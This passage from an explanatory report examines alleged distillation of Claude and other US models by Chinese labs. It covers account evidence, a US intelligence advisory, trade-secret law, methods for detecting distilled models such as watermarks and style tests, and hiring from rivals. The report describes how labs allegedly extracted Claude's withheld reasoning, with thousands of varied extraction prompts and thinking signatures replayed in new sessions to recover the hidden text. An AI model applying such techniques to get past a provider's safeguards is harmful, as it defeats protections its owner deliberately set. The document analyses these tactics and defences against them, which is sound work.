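Resellers do need to hide, though. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so people there buy it from proxy services, known as transfer stations, that open accounts under false names. Many of their customers just want help with ordinary work. If 50 of the 200 others were resellers of this kind, instead of 2, the proportion of harvesters would be 19%. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the US think tank SCSP, also cautions that a relay doesn't prove that all its customers are distilling.

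Requests that are useful mainly for training are better evidence. Anthropic withholds Claude's full reasoning traces, the steps Claude writes before answering, from users because they show a student model how to reach an answer. Its September report describes a lab that sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different trick to extract the traces, and then launched a larger campaign with the tricks that had worked. A security researcher might test the tricks, but would have no obvious reason to launch the larger campaign.

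### DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

The three laboratories Anthropic accused in February 2026 were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax. Their shares of the 16 million exchanges were very unequal.

| Lab | Exchanges | Main targets | Basis for naming the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
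| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure and timing that matched its product plans |

Metadata is the information that accompanies a request, such as where it came from and what software sent it. Anthropic also compared internet addresses and, in some cases, heard from other companies that had seen the same actors on their services. It attributed all three campaigns with "high confidence". As when intelligence agencies use it, the phrase describes the quality of the evidence rather than a probability.

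DeepSeek's accounts showed the clearest coordination, with identical patterns, matching timing and shared payment methods. Some prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Others asked it to grade answers against a list of criteria, which would let DeepSeek use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. A third set asked for censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Few developers outside China need such versions, so these prompts are good evidence that the customer is Chinese, but they do little to identify the customer.

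Anthropic caught MiniMax during the campaign, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. According to SecureWorld, the US agencies take this as evidence that MiniMax was watching for new releases and had its infrastructure ready. A fast switch is weak evidence of harvesting, because many honest customers also switch on the first day. But if accounts under unrelated names all switch at once, someone probably controls them all.

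Matching metadata to a lab's employees shows that they used Claude, but not that the lab trained on the answers, since engineers at AI companies also use competitors' models to write code or to see how good they are. Anthropic's evidence of training is the content of the requests and, for MiniMax, also their timing. The match with MiniMax's product plans would be more convincing if Anthropic had said how close it was, because a lab that frequently releases models usually has one coming soon.

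### Seven labs by September 2026

In its September report, Anthropic named those three labs again, along with Alibaba, Xiaomi, SenseTime and Zhipu (known as Z.ai outside China). It gave totals for five of the seven, and the daily averages below are calculated from those totals.

| Lab | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
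| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the observation periods differ, so the totals don't reliably show who harvested most. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate is more than three times as high. That rate might also be unrepresentative if the 14 days observed were unusually busy. The Alibaba figure can't be added to an earlier one because the two periods overlap. SCSP cites the earlier figure from a June disclosure, in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June.

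Alibaba's software added a fixed instruction to each request, which made Claude write its reasoning between text tags before answering. According to Anthropic, Alibaba saved the results as training data for three generations of its Qwen models. It also used Claude to help build its systems for training models. Using a rival's model to write code is different from harvesting its answers, even if the owner's terms forbid both.

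Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers, with Moonshot relaying almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Outsiders could in principle check such a claim while the relaying is going on, using the tests that compare two services' answers to see whether they run the same model.

Both labs also found a way around the protection on Claude's reasoning. Claude returns a coded reference to its reasoning, called a thinking signature, instead of the full text. Anthropic's system uses the signature to look up the reasoning later in the conversation. The labs saved the signature, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. This is much stronger evidence of harvesting than a large number of coding questions, because its only apparent purpose is to obtain text that Anthropic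 had withheld.

Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations through Claude to make training data. Most of this traffic began when a free trial of one of Xiaomi's models was ending, and Anthropic thinks Xiaomi may have offered the trial to collect those conversations. The timing fits that explanation, but companies often offer free trials, and a surge of new users would produce a surge of saved conversations whatever the motive.

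The counts therefore combine several activities. A relayed customer request, a score out of ten and a long worked solution to a coding problem may each count as one exchange. Anthropic reports that most of Zhipu's traffic over ten days in June went to cleaning up material it had already harvested.

### From an account to a lab

Resellers make attribution harder. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Some accounts in these pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the 151 million figure depends on how Anthropic divided the shared traffic. In February Anthropic described a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed harvesting requests with those of unrelated customers.

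A lab can also harvest answers without asking the questions itself. Some resellers save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such transcripts, and traffic records alone would show only the original users and the reseller. MiniMax allegedly set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no visible connection to it. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to harvest conversations, though a reseller that only wanted to make money might also offer just the models its customers can't get elsewhere.

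Anthropic reports that SenseTime's engineers used Claude to write the software for distillation and to launch and monitor training runs. This may have given Anthropic its best evidence about SenseTime. If the report is right, Anthropic had something close to SenseTime's internal engineering records, which a model's owner normally sees only through discovery in a lawsuit. Such records could show that a rival used the model's answers as well as received them. Anthropic would not have had this evidence if SenseTime had written its code with another company's model.

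### The joint advisory

In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that six companies extracted billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting in late 2024 at the latest. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu). Anthropic's list includes all of them except StepFun, and also includes Xiaomi and SenseTime.

The agencies add that this was "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they are using the intelligence agencies' standard scale, "likely" means a 55–80% probability. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that knowing about the activity is different from directing it, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state coordination in the advisory.

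The agencies also advise AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to compare what they see. A harvester that splits its requests among several providers may look unremarkable to each of them. It can also move from one to another. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that new safeguards had left distillers with 90–99% less data to harvest, according to EconoTimes. That month, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities Through Distillation* (2026) covered allegations that the two labs had turned to OpenAI's flagship model after Anthropic tightened its defences. The allegations come largely from anonymous sources and American AI providers, and no technical evidence has been made public. If they are true, a drop in suspicious traffic at one company can partly mean that harvesters have moved to another.

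The agencies' most controversial advice is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected harvesters without telling them. A harvester that knew could switch accounts. The Next Web objects that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and can't find out. In the earlier example, 93% of the customers flagged on the first three signs were innocent. An owner should want much stronger evidence before altering a customer's answers than before asking for proof of identity.

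The advisory's largest claim is that distillation is "the critical core" of these companies' AI development, not a supplement to it. The agencies cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence, but scale can't establish the claim. That would require knowing how good the companies' models would have been without the harvested answers, and EconoTimes notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

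Distillation could account for a tiny part of a model's training data and still supply an important part of its ability, so the figure of billions of tokens doesn't show how much it contributed. Ten billion tokens would be only 0.5% of the roughly two trillion on which Meta pre-trained Llama 2, an older model. But developers use harvested answers mainly in post-training, where researchers have had good results with as few as 1,000 examples.

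### Do the dates fit?

The advisory lists American models that it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous, was built on V3, a general model. Readers can check the list against the dates the companies released their models. DeepSeek kept the names R1 and V3 for several later versions, so the table includes those too.

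| DeepSeek model | Release date | Models on the list that had newly become available |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | None |
| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 previews, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The original V3 and R1 can't have been trained on answers from any Claude model on the list, because the earliest, Claude 3.7, came out after them, in February 2025. Updated versions explain some of the entries. R1-0528 could have been trained on answers from Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews, although Claude Sonnet 4 had been out for only six days when R1-0528 was released.

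OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, both after any reasonable reading of "mid-2025". If "V3" includes V3.1 and V3.2, DeepSeek could have used both models, but then the campaign lasted longer than the advisory says. Either the advisory's list of models or its dates must be wrong. The agencies may have merged evidence from two periods, which would be a drafting error and no reason to think that DeepSeek harvested nothing. Still, the inconsistency is a reason to give less weight to the advisory's other details unless someone else confirms them.

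GPT-oss-20b is also an odd entry on the list of models that Moonshot allegedly distilled. OpenAI published its weights in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use them, so Moonshot could have run the model on its own machines without a false account.

A second argument about dates concerns Fable 5, Anthropic's top generally available model when Moonshot released Kimi K3. US officials accused Moonshot in July 2026 of distilling Fable 5 to make K3, and the advisory repeats this. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. He concluded sarcastically that Moonshot had trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

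His dates leave out an earlier release. On 24 June, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the US had put export controls on Fable 5 two weeks earlier, which led Anthropic to shut off access for everyone. So the model was already available in early June, about five weeks before K3's launch. Moonshot could also have added Fable's answers in the last stage of K3's training, rather than training it on them from scratch.

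Xian's reply therefore doesn't rule out the charge, but Anthropic's own report does little to support it. In September Anthropic wrote that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or its more powerful Mythos models. The only attempt on Fable it describes is by Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards. Anthropic says the vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot relayed in the ten-day episode went to Opus, an older line of Claude models. The agencies may have seen other evidence, but they would need to show it.

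### The replies and the limits of the evidence

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that some US companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. Neither point answers the charge about false accounts. A developer that publishes a model for others to use has usually given some permission, whereas Anthropic refuses to serve China.

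*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the foreign ministry likewise dismissed "unfounded accusations". None of the six companies had responded to The Next Web's requests for comment when it covered the advisory.

Several AI experts quoted by Shen complained that US officials had given no evidence for the claims about K3. Anthropic has published much more, but mostly counts and descriptions. Outsiders can't recalculate its figures because Anthropic holds the request logs, payment records and metadata. It also competes with the labs it accuses, and it has argued that their campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China. Neither fact is evidence that the counts are wrong. An independent examiner could check the counts much more thoroughly with access to a random sample of the logs.

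Two other companies have reported similar activity, which makes it less likely that Anthropic misread its own traffic. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and had disguised their access through third-party routers. Google reported an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. These reports aren't fully independent of Anthropic's, because Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, which may then look for the same patterns.

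Even a perfect count of exchanges would not show how much a rival gained. Just Security, which favours sanctions on the labs, accepts that a campaign's benefit is difficult to judge from outside and depends on how well the lab can use the data. In June, Axios reported that a leaderboard put Zhipu's GLM-5.2 alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5, yet Anthropic attributed about 44 times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Zhipu. Some of Zhipu's exchanges took place in July, after GLM-5.2 was released, so they can't have contributed to it. In its experiments, Anthropic found that distillation could produce significant gains with fewer exchanges than the labs had collected, which makes a benefit plausible but doesn't show what any particular lab did with the answers.

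### Trade secret theft or breach of contract

Someone who opens accounts under false names and uses the answers to train a competing model has broken the owner's terms of use. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, went further and described Moonshot's alleged distillation as "stealing proprietary US technology". The law is unsettled, and Just Security calls it a "novel question" whether systematically extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets.

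A harvester can argue that an owner can't keep its answers secret while selling them to the public, and that asking a product questions to learn how it behaves is reverse engineering, which the Defend Trade Secrets Act allows. Shen's experts also point out that a model's output isn't copyrighted, but that matters less because information can be a trade secret without copyright protection.

In the owner's favor, the Act lists misrepresentation among the improper means of learning a secret, and a false identity is a misrepresentation. The owner could also argue that the secret is the model's overall ability, which nobody can learn from a few answers. *Compulife v. Newman* is a partial precedent. In that case, a competitor had used an automated program to copy a company's database of insurance quotes, and in 2020 a federal appeals court held that the public's access to individual quotes didn't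 by itself defeat the trade secret claim. But those defendants copied entries from a database, while a harvester gets new text that the model writes on request.

The owner has a stronger case over reasoning traces than over ordinary answers, because it withholds the traces. A defendant might still argue that the owner never reasonably protected a secret that anyone could extract with the right prompt.

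Whether a rival lab collected the model's answers itself or bought them from a reseller affects whom the owner can sue. A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, and a lab that bought transcripts from a reseller may never have accepted the owner's terms. Trade secret law can still apply if the buyer knew, or had reason to know, that the reseller had used improper means.

Criminal prosecution is another option. Just Security suggests the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, may apply more directly than trade secret law, because the harvesters used fraudulent credentials to get around access restrictions. Prosecutors would not have to show that the answers were secret. They would still have trouble bringing anyone in China to trial, which is why Just Security prefers trade restrictions. The government can impose these if it has "reasonable cause to believe"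 that a company is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, a much lower standard than a criminal court's.

Just Security also discusses the charge that American labs are hypocritical because they trained their own models on data scraped from the internet. A ruling that collecting text in bulk against its provider's terms is theft could be used against those labs too.

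## Signs in a finished model that it learned from another model's answers

An owner's request logs can show that a rival collected its model's answers, but usually not what the rival did with them. The rival's finished model may show whether it was trained on them, because such training can leave traces of the original model's name, phrasing and mistakes. But text from the public web can leave the same traces in a model whose developer never harvested any answers.

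### A model that gives another model's name

The sign people usually notice first is a chatbot that calls itself Claude or ChatGPT when it is neither. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, measured how often 16 models do this. They wrote 12 prompts that raise the question of identity indirectly. One asks the model to imagine a museum exhibit about itself in 50 years' time and complete the sentence "This creation was developed by". An AI agent held ten conversations per prompt with each model, asking up to three follow-up questions, and another AI model judged the results. The score is

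wrong-identity rate = conversations in which the model directly claims a false identity ÷ all conversations

| Model | Developer | Wrong-identity rate |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Alibaba | 74% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | StepFun | 66% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Moonshot | 61% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Alibaba | 14% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Moonshot | 11% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | xAI | Near 0% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | OpenAI | Near 0% |

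Most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

These rates could also come from ordinary web data, which contain a lot of AI output. People post their conversations with chatbots, and many of those contain a line such as "I am ChatGPT". A model trained on enough of this text learns to name one of a few famous companies when asked who made it. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes a related confusion, in which a model gives out links to another company's service, and traces it to general training data that mention popular services. The museum prompt also encourages made-up answers. Krishna and Jain accept that some of the answers may be hallucinations, and they call their results correlative.

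A model that gives its own name correctly may also have learned from another model's answers. According to the Taiwanese news report *美AI巨頭指控中企竊取模型 智譜AI逆勢崛起擬雙重上市* (葉, 2026), Elon Musk confirmed in federal court that xAI had partly used OpenAI's models to train Grok. Yet the Grok model in the table almost never claimed a false identity, though Musk may have been talking about a different version. A developer can delete every mention of "ChatGPT" from its training data with a simple search, or train the model to give the right name. Something like this may explain why Kimi's rate fell from 61% to 11% between two versions. So a wrong name probably has a likelihood ratio not far above 1, and is a reason to run better tests.

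### Style and shared mistakes

A model's name is easier to remove from its answers than its writing style. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, collected answers to 799 prompts from eight models of different families and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier picked the right model for a new answer 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Paraphrasing the whole answer reduced this to 72%. When the researchers also trimmed the beginning and end and removed formatting, punctuation and capital letters, accuracy was still 56%.

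A student model doesn't necessarily write like its teacher. Modarres and colleagues also tested the classifier on three pairs of teacher and student, and it told the two apart 75%, 78% and 99.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An investigator therefore needs to find whatever part of the teacher's style the student has inherited. *Who Taught You That?* (2025), which posed the problem of picking a student's teacher from a list of candidates, looked for it in recurring sequences of parts of speech, such as "adjective, noun, preposition".

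Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, use probabilities instead. They start with a small open-weight model and make one lightly adapted copy for each candidate family (GPT, Claude and Gemini), trained to predict that family's writing. For each text from the suspect, they calculate

z = (s − s₀ − μ) ÷ σ

Here s is the average log-probability per token under one family's copy, and s₀ is the same average under the unadapted model. The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from texts by two unrelated families, Mistral and Llama. The method attributes the text to the family with the highest z.

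Ko and colleagues tested the method on six published models whose developers had named the teacher. For each model, it assigned between 63% and 94% of the texts to the right family. But this calculation always picks one of the three families, even for a model that learned from none of them. They therefore also measure the share of texts that no family's copy predicts better than the unadapted model does. That share was at most 30% for the six distilled models, and 68% and 75% for two models with no reported distillation from the three families.

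The two undistilled models in this comparison, Falcon3 and Granite 3.0, date from late 2024. The web now contains much more AI writing, so a model trained on it in 2026 would pick up some of that style even if its developer hadn't harvested another model's answers. A fair control is a model trained at about the same time as the suspect, on similar public data, without harvested answers.

Shared mistakes need the same kind of control. The usual statistic is

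error overlap = questions on which both models give the same wrong answer ÷ questions that both get wrong

Suppose a suspect model and the owner's model get the same 200 multiple-choice questions wrong, and give the same wrong answer to 120 of them, an overlap of 60%. With three wrong options per question, random errors would match about 33% of the time. But models trained on the same misleading web pages tend to make the same errors. If control models from the same year overlap with the owner's model by 42–48%, the suspect's excess is about 15 percentage points, not 27. Unusual shared errors are better evidence than common ones, because an invented citation that appears nowhere on the web has fewer innocent explanations than a popular misconception.

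### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found a control that is often available: an earlier version of the suspect itself. They give both versions the same answers from each candidate teacher and calculate

score = average log-probability per token under the suspect − the same under its earlier version

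If the developer trained the suspect on one teacher's answers after making the earlier version, the probability of that teacher's text should have risen more between the two versions than the probability of any other model's text. Habits that both versions picked up from the web roughly cancel out.

The researchers fine-tuned four small models on answers from three teachers, using two sets of prompts, and kept the 19 students that improved. They then tried to identify each student's teacher from four candidates, using prompts that weren't in its training data. The score identified the right teacher for all 19. Log-probability alone, without the earlier version for comparison, never identified the right teacher when that teacher was Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B, because some text is easy for any model to predict. In one run, the right teacher ranked first after only 32 training examples.

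The method also picked the right teacher from ten candidates for seven published models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy fell from 100% to zero when it had only R1's final answers and not its reasoning traces. Outsiders would have this problem with Claude, since Anthropic withholds Claude's full reasoning, but Anthropic could run the test on the original traces.

Picking the best match from a list is easier than deciding whether the real teacher is on the list. To decide that, Rawat and colleagues require the top candidate to lead the runner-up by a set margin. They tested this rule by removing the true teacher from the list and checking whether the rule named another model instead. It did so in none of 19 cases when they had set the margin using other students of the same teachers, but in 5 when they had set it without any students of the removed teacher. The rule also missed six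 of the seven students of Llama 3.3, a teacher that doesn't produce reasoning traces.

Their tests on models with undisclosed training show how hard it is to work out which model learned from which. Alibaba's QwQ-32B matched DeepSeek-R1 best, which fits the release dates, since R1 came out between QwQ's preview and its final version. DeepSeek-R1 in turn matched OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS matched R1 and the QwQ preview. All of these models may have inherited their style from o1, so the GPT-OSS result alone doesn't establish that OpenAI distilled DeepSeek. That result is also the least reliable, because the only earlier OpenAI model available for comparison was the very old GPT-2 XL.

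A separate check uses o1's unusually frequent special characters. The researchers measured how much less probable o1's text becomes under each tested model when plain codes replace those characters. The increase in loss, relative to the earlier version, was 0.057–0.073 for four models trained on o1's answers, at most 0.037 for nine control models, and 0.94 for DeepSeek-R1. Three of the controls also had statistically significant increases, so an investigator should look at the size of the increase as well as its p-value.

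### Watermarks that pass to the student

An owner can plant a pattern in its model's answers that no other source of text contains, which avoids arguments about whether a resemblance arose naturally. The best-studied pattern is the "green list" watermark. Before the model picks each token, the software uses a secret key and the previous few tokens to select a random half of the vocabulary, called green, and makes those tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice because the green half changes with every new context.

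A student model trained on watermarked text picks up a weaker version of the watermark's preference for certain tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) calls this effect radioactivity. It found that training on watermarked text could be detected with high confidence, while training on unmarked text was hard to detect in realistic conditions.

To test a suspect, the owner gives it n pieces of text, each ending in different tokens, and calculates g, the fraction of the next tokens that are green. A model that has never learned from the marked text picks green half the time. The count then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n coin tosses, as *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) explains. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a simple upper bound:

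p = e^(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

If 51% of 10,000 tokens are green, p is about 0.14, which is unremarkable, but with the same percentage of 100,000 tokens, p is about two in a billion.

This bound is the main advantage of watermarks over style. Because the owner chose the key at random, it can calculate the false-positive rate before testing any rival, without finding control models or knowing what the rival's model was trained on. Xu and colleagues checked the formula on 100 student models trained on unmarked text, and false positives never exceeded the predicted rate.

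Their own method makes the mark easier for a student to learn. It uses a small stand-in for the unknown student, called a proxy, and adjusts the teacher's preference for each token in proportion to

Δ = q × (G − L)

where q is the probability the proxy gives the token, G is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other, and L is the total probability of all green tokens. If L is 0.5, a green token with a probability of 0.4 gets a boost of 0.2, while one with a probability of 0.001 gets almost none. The ordinary watermark boosts both equally, which wastes effort on words the student would hardly ever use and makes the teacher's text odder.

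In the most realistic trial, the student was a different model from the proxy, and the testers saw only the student's text and didn't have its exact training data. The new method detected 55% of students with no false positives, compared with 24% for the ordinary watermark.

At that setting, the teacher solved only about 67% of the maths problems, compared with about 80% at a weaker one. No company would impose that loss of accuracy on all its customers, and Xu and colleagues expect owners to mark only the answers to suspicious requests.

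Owners can also plant signatures inside the model. In a small experiment in 2026, independent researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that whenever one of 32 chosen neurons was active, a secret pattern of 256 tokens became slightly more or less likely. They distilled it into a student model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and compared the student's match to the secret pattern with its match to 1,000 random ones. The match was clear when the student had learned from the teacher's full probabilities. When it had learned only from the teacher's text, as most harvesters must, the match was 2.3 standard deviations above the random average (p = 0.012), which fell short of the researchers' threshold.

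### Several teachers, rewritten data and reinforcement learning

Experiments usually involve one teacher model and one round of training, but real developers don't always follow that design. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relays a Reuters report that Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic block its access to theirs. A model trained on the answers of four others may not strongly resemble any of them.

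Mixing weakens a watermark too, though the owner can compensate by testing more tokens. If a student trained entirely on marked answers picks green tokens 52% of the time instead of the expected 50%, the owner needs about 14,000 tokens to reach a p-value of 10⁻⁵. If only 5% of the training data is marked and the excess shrinks in proportion, from 2 percentage points to 0.1, the owner needs about 5.8 million. That is a lot of text to test, but *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports a p-value of 10⁻⁵ with no more than 5% of the fine-tuning data watermarked.

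Filtering the data damages these signs less than paraphrasing does, because a developer that keeps only correct answers still keeps their wording. A watermark's green list depends on the exact preceding tokens, which paraphrasing changes. Paraphrasing also complicates tests of style, and Rawat and colleagues don't know whether their method would point to the model that wrote an answer, the one that rewrote it, or neither. They also cite work showing that further training can often weaken or remove watermarks.

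Reinforcement learning after distillation is the least tested case. It rewards a model for good results, not for keeping or losing a teacher's phrasing. Rawat and colleagues tested only student models whose last stage of training was imitation, so the success rates they report may not apply to a model that then went through long reinforcement learning.

A rival can also use a teacher in reinforcement learning without training the student to imitate its text, as DeepSeek may have done with the grades it allegedly got from Claude. A student trained this way could gain ability from Claude without writing like it, and a grade out of ten is too short to carry a watermark. No test in this section would reliably detect this kind of training.

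### Did Zhipu's GLM models learn from Claude?

In mid-2026 people said that Zhipu's GLM models resembled Claude. Ko and colleagues later measured the resemblance. The table gives the share of each model's texts that their method assigned to each model family.

| Model | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 31.5% | 63.6% | 4.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.2% | 84.7% | 0.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 14.8% | 85.2% | 0.0% |
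| MiniMax-M2.7-Turbo | 6.2% | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 56.4% | 43.6% | 0.1% |
| Four South Korean models | 59–73% | 26–40% | 0.2–1.4% |

GLM-5.2 scores about as high as the models with known teachers. Some of that score may be error, because the method tends to misclassify newer models from other families as Claude. In a harder test with five candidate families, the method assigned 24% of texts by newer GPT models and 53% of texts by newer Gemini models to Claude. Errors of that size probably don't account for all of GLM-5.2's score.

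The South Korean models are the closest thing here to controls. Their developers released them in 2026 and so had access to much the same public web as GLM-5.2's developer, but none of the models had a Claude share above 40%. The South Korean developers may have used different data or distilled other models themselves. Even so, the 45-point gap suggests that GLM-5.2 got its style from something more specific than general web text.

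Zhipu might have harvested Claude's answers, bought transcripts from a reseller, used published collections of Claude conversations, or trained on the outputs of Kimi or MiniMax, which also write like Claude. Any of these would make GLM sound like Claude, so the 84.7% figure barely helps to distinguish between them.

The account evidence points to harvesting. But the 17 days of Zhipu traffic that Anthropic counted were in June and July, which is probably too late to explain why GLM-5.1 already resembled Claude.

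Anthropic could connect the two kinds of evidence by testing GLM-5.2 on the exact answers Claude gave the suspected accounts before GLM-5.2's release. For each answer, Anthropic would have the same version of Claude respond to the same prompt again and keep the new answer private. GLM-5.2 should assign slightly higher probability to the original answers if it was trained on them, and equal probability to both, on average, if it only absorbed Claude's style. If the original answer got the higher probability in 560 of 1,000 pairs, the odds of a result at least that high arising by chance would be less than 1 in 10,000.

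| If GLM-5.2 learned from | Prefers the sent answers to new ones | Contains a watermark used only for the suspected accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that Zhipu harvested | Yes | Yes |
| Transcripts bought from a reseller | Only if they came from those accounts | Only if they came from those accounts |
| Published Claude conversations | No | No |
| Outputs of Kimi or MiniMax | No | No, unless those labs shared the accounts |

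The watermark has to be specific to the suspected accounts. If Anthropic put the same mark in everyone's answers, customers would post some of those answers online, and an innocent developer could train on them and pick up the mark. Using separate keys for separate groups of accounts would also help trace indirect copying, since a GLM model that contained the mark from Moonshot's accounts would probably have learned from Moonshot's model, Kimi.

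Comparing sent and new answers can be unreliable. Xu and colleagues note that tests for whether a model saw particular texts in pre-training mostly do little better than chance. Such tests work better on fine-tuning data, where harvested answers usually end up, but Zhipu could have rewritten the answers before training on them. Anthropic would also need GLM-5.2's probabilities. A watermark test can work with text alone, but only if Anthropic was already watermarking the answers when Zhipu collected them.

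## What hiring from a rival reveals

A rival that wants to know how an AI company trains its models can hire people who have trained them. Their knowledge doesn't pass through a monitored server and may leave no trace in the rival's next model. Investigators therefore look at who left, what job they took, and what they copied before leaving. Most such hiring is lawful, so xAI and Apple, which have both sued OpenAI over it, have had to look for evidence of more than the hiring itself.

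### Skill, memory and files

Knowing that reinforcement learning often becomes unstable, and how to steady it, is a general skill, but the exact settings that steadied the owner's last model are a secret, even if an engineer only remembers them. An engineer who leaves with those settings on a USB stick has also taken the secret as a file.

A new employer may freely use a hire's skill, but it may not knowingly use a trade secret the hire knows without the owner's consent. This holds even if nobody copied anything, because the federal definition of a trade secret applies regardless of "whether or how" the information is stored. Ding was therefore only partly right when he told a Chinese start-up that documents are confidential but a person's knowledge is not once they leave a job. Taking files usually breaks an employment agreement, but it isn't misappropriation if the files contain no trade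 secrets, as with a folder of payslips and published papers.

Copying files leaves records with names and dates, but when a former employee simply remembers a secret, its owner often knows only that the person knew it and that the rival later did something similar. Even the former employee may not be sure whether they used it, because after five years at one lab, few engineers could say which of their habits came from published papers and which from the lab's private experiments.

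### Signs in the hiring

The most visible sign, and one of the weakest, is several people leaving one team for the same rival. Staff resign in clusters after the company pays bonuses, reorganises a team or appoints an unpopular manager, and the first to leave often recommends the others to the new employer. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor quoted in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), points out that hiring hundreds of a competitor's employees is not illegal in California.

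Honest hiring also puts people in new jobs that closely match their old ones. xAI alleged that one of its finance executives, who knew its plans for expanding its data centres, went on to manage chip purchases and construction at OpenAI. Any company filling that job would look for someone who had done it elsewhere. The match still helps an investigator narrow down which secrets the person could have passed on.

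Candidates contact recruiters through encrypted apps to hide their job search from their employers. The content of the messages matters more than the choice of app. xAI claimed that OpenAI's recruiter had used a cloud storage link to solicit stolen code. According to Beck Reed Riden, OpenAI answered with screenshots of the recruiter's emails and said that the link led to a packet about employee benefits.

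If a project starts soon after a hire, the company may have planned the project first and hired people to build it. Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) itself describes events in that order: OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it was buying io, a hardware start-up, and then hired scores of Apple engineers. An investigator can check when the company approved the project or first advertised the jobs.

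Downloads during job talks can be much stronger evidence, depending on what the person copied. Suppose the talks last six weeks, and an engineer copies a large batch of files for ordinary reasons every ten weeks on average, at random times. The chance of this happening during the talks is about 45%, so the timing has a likelihood ratio of at most 2.2. Copying an entire code base to a personal account is far rarer. If an honest engineer did that once in 20 years, the chance of it happening during the talks would be about 0.6%, and the ratio could be as high as 170. These rates are invented, and even a ratio of 170 supports only the claim that the employee took something.

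### xAI v. Li

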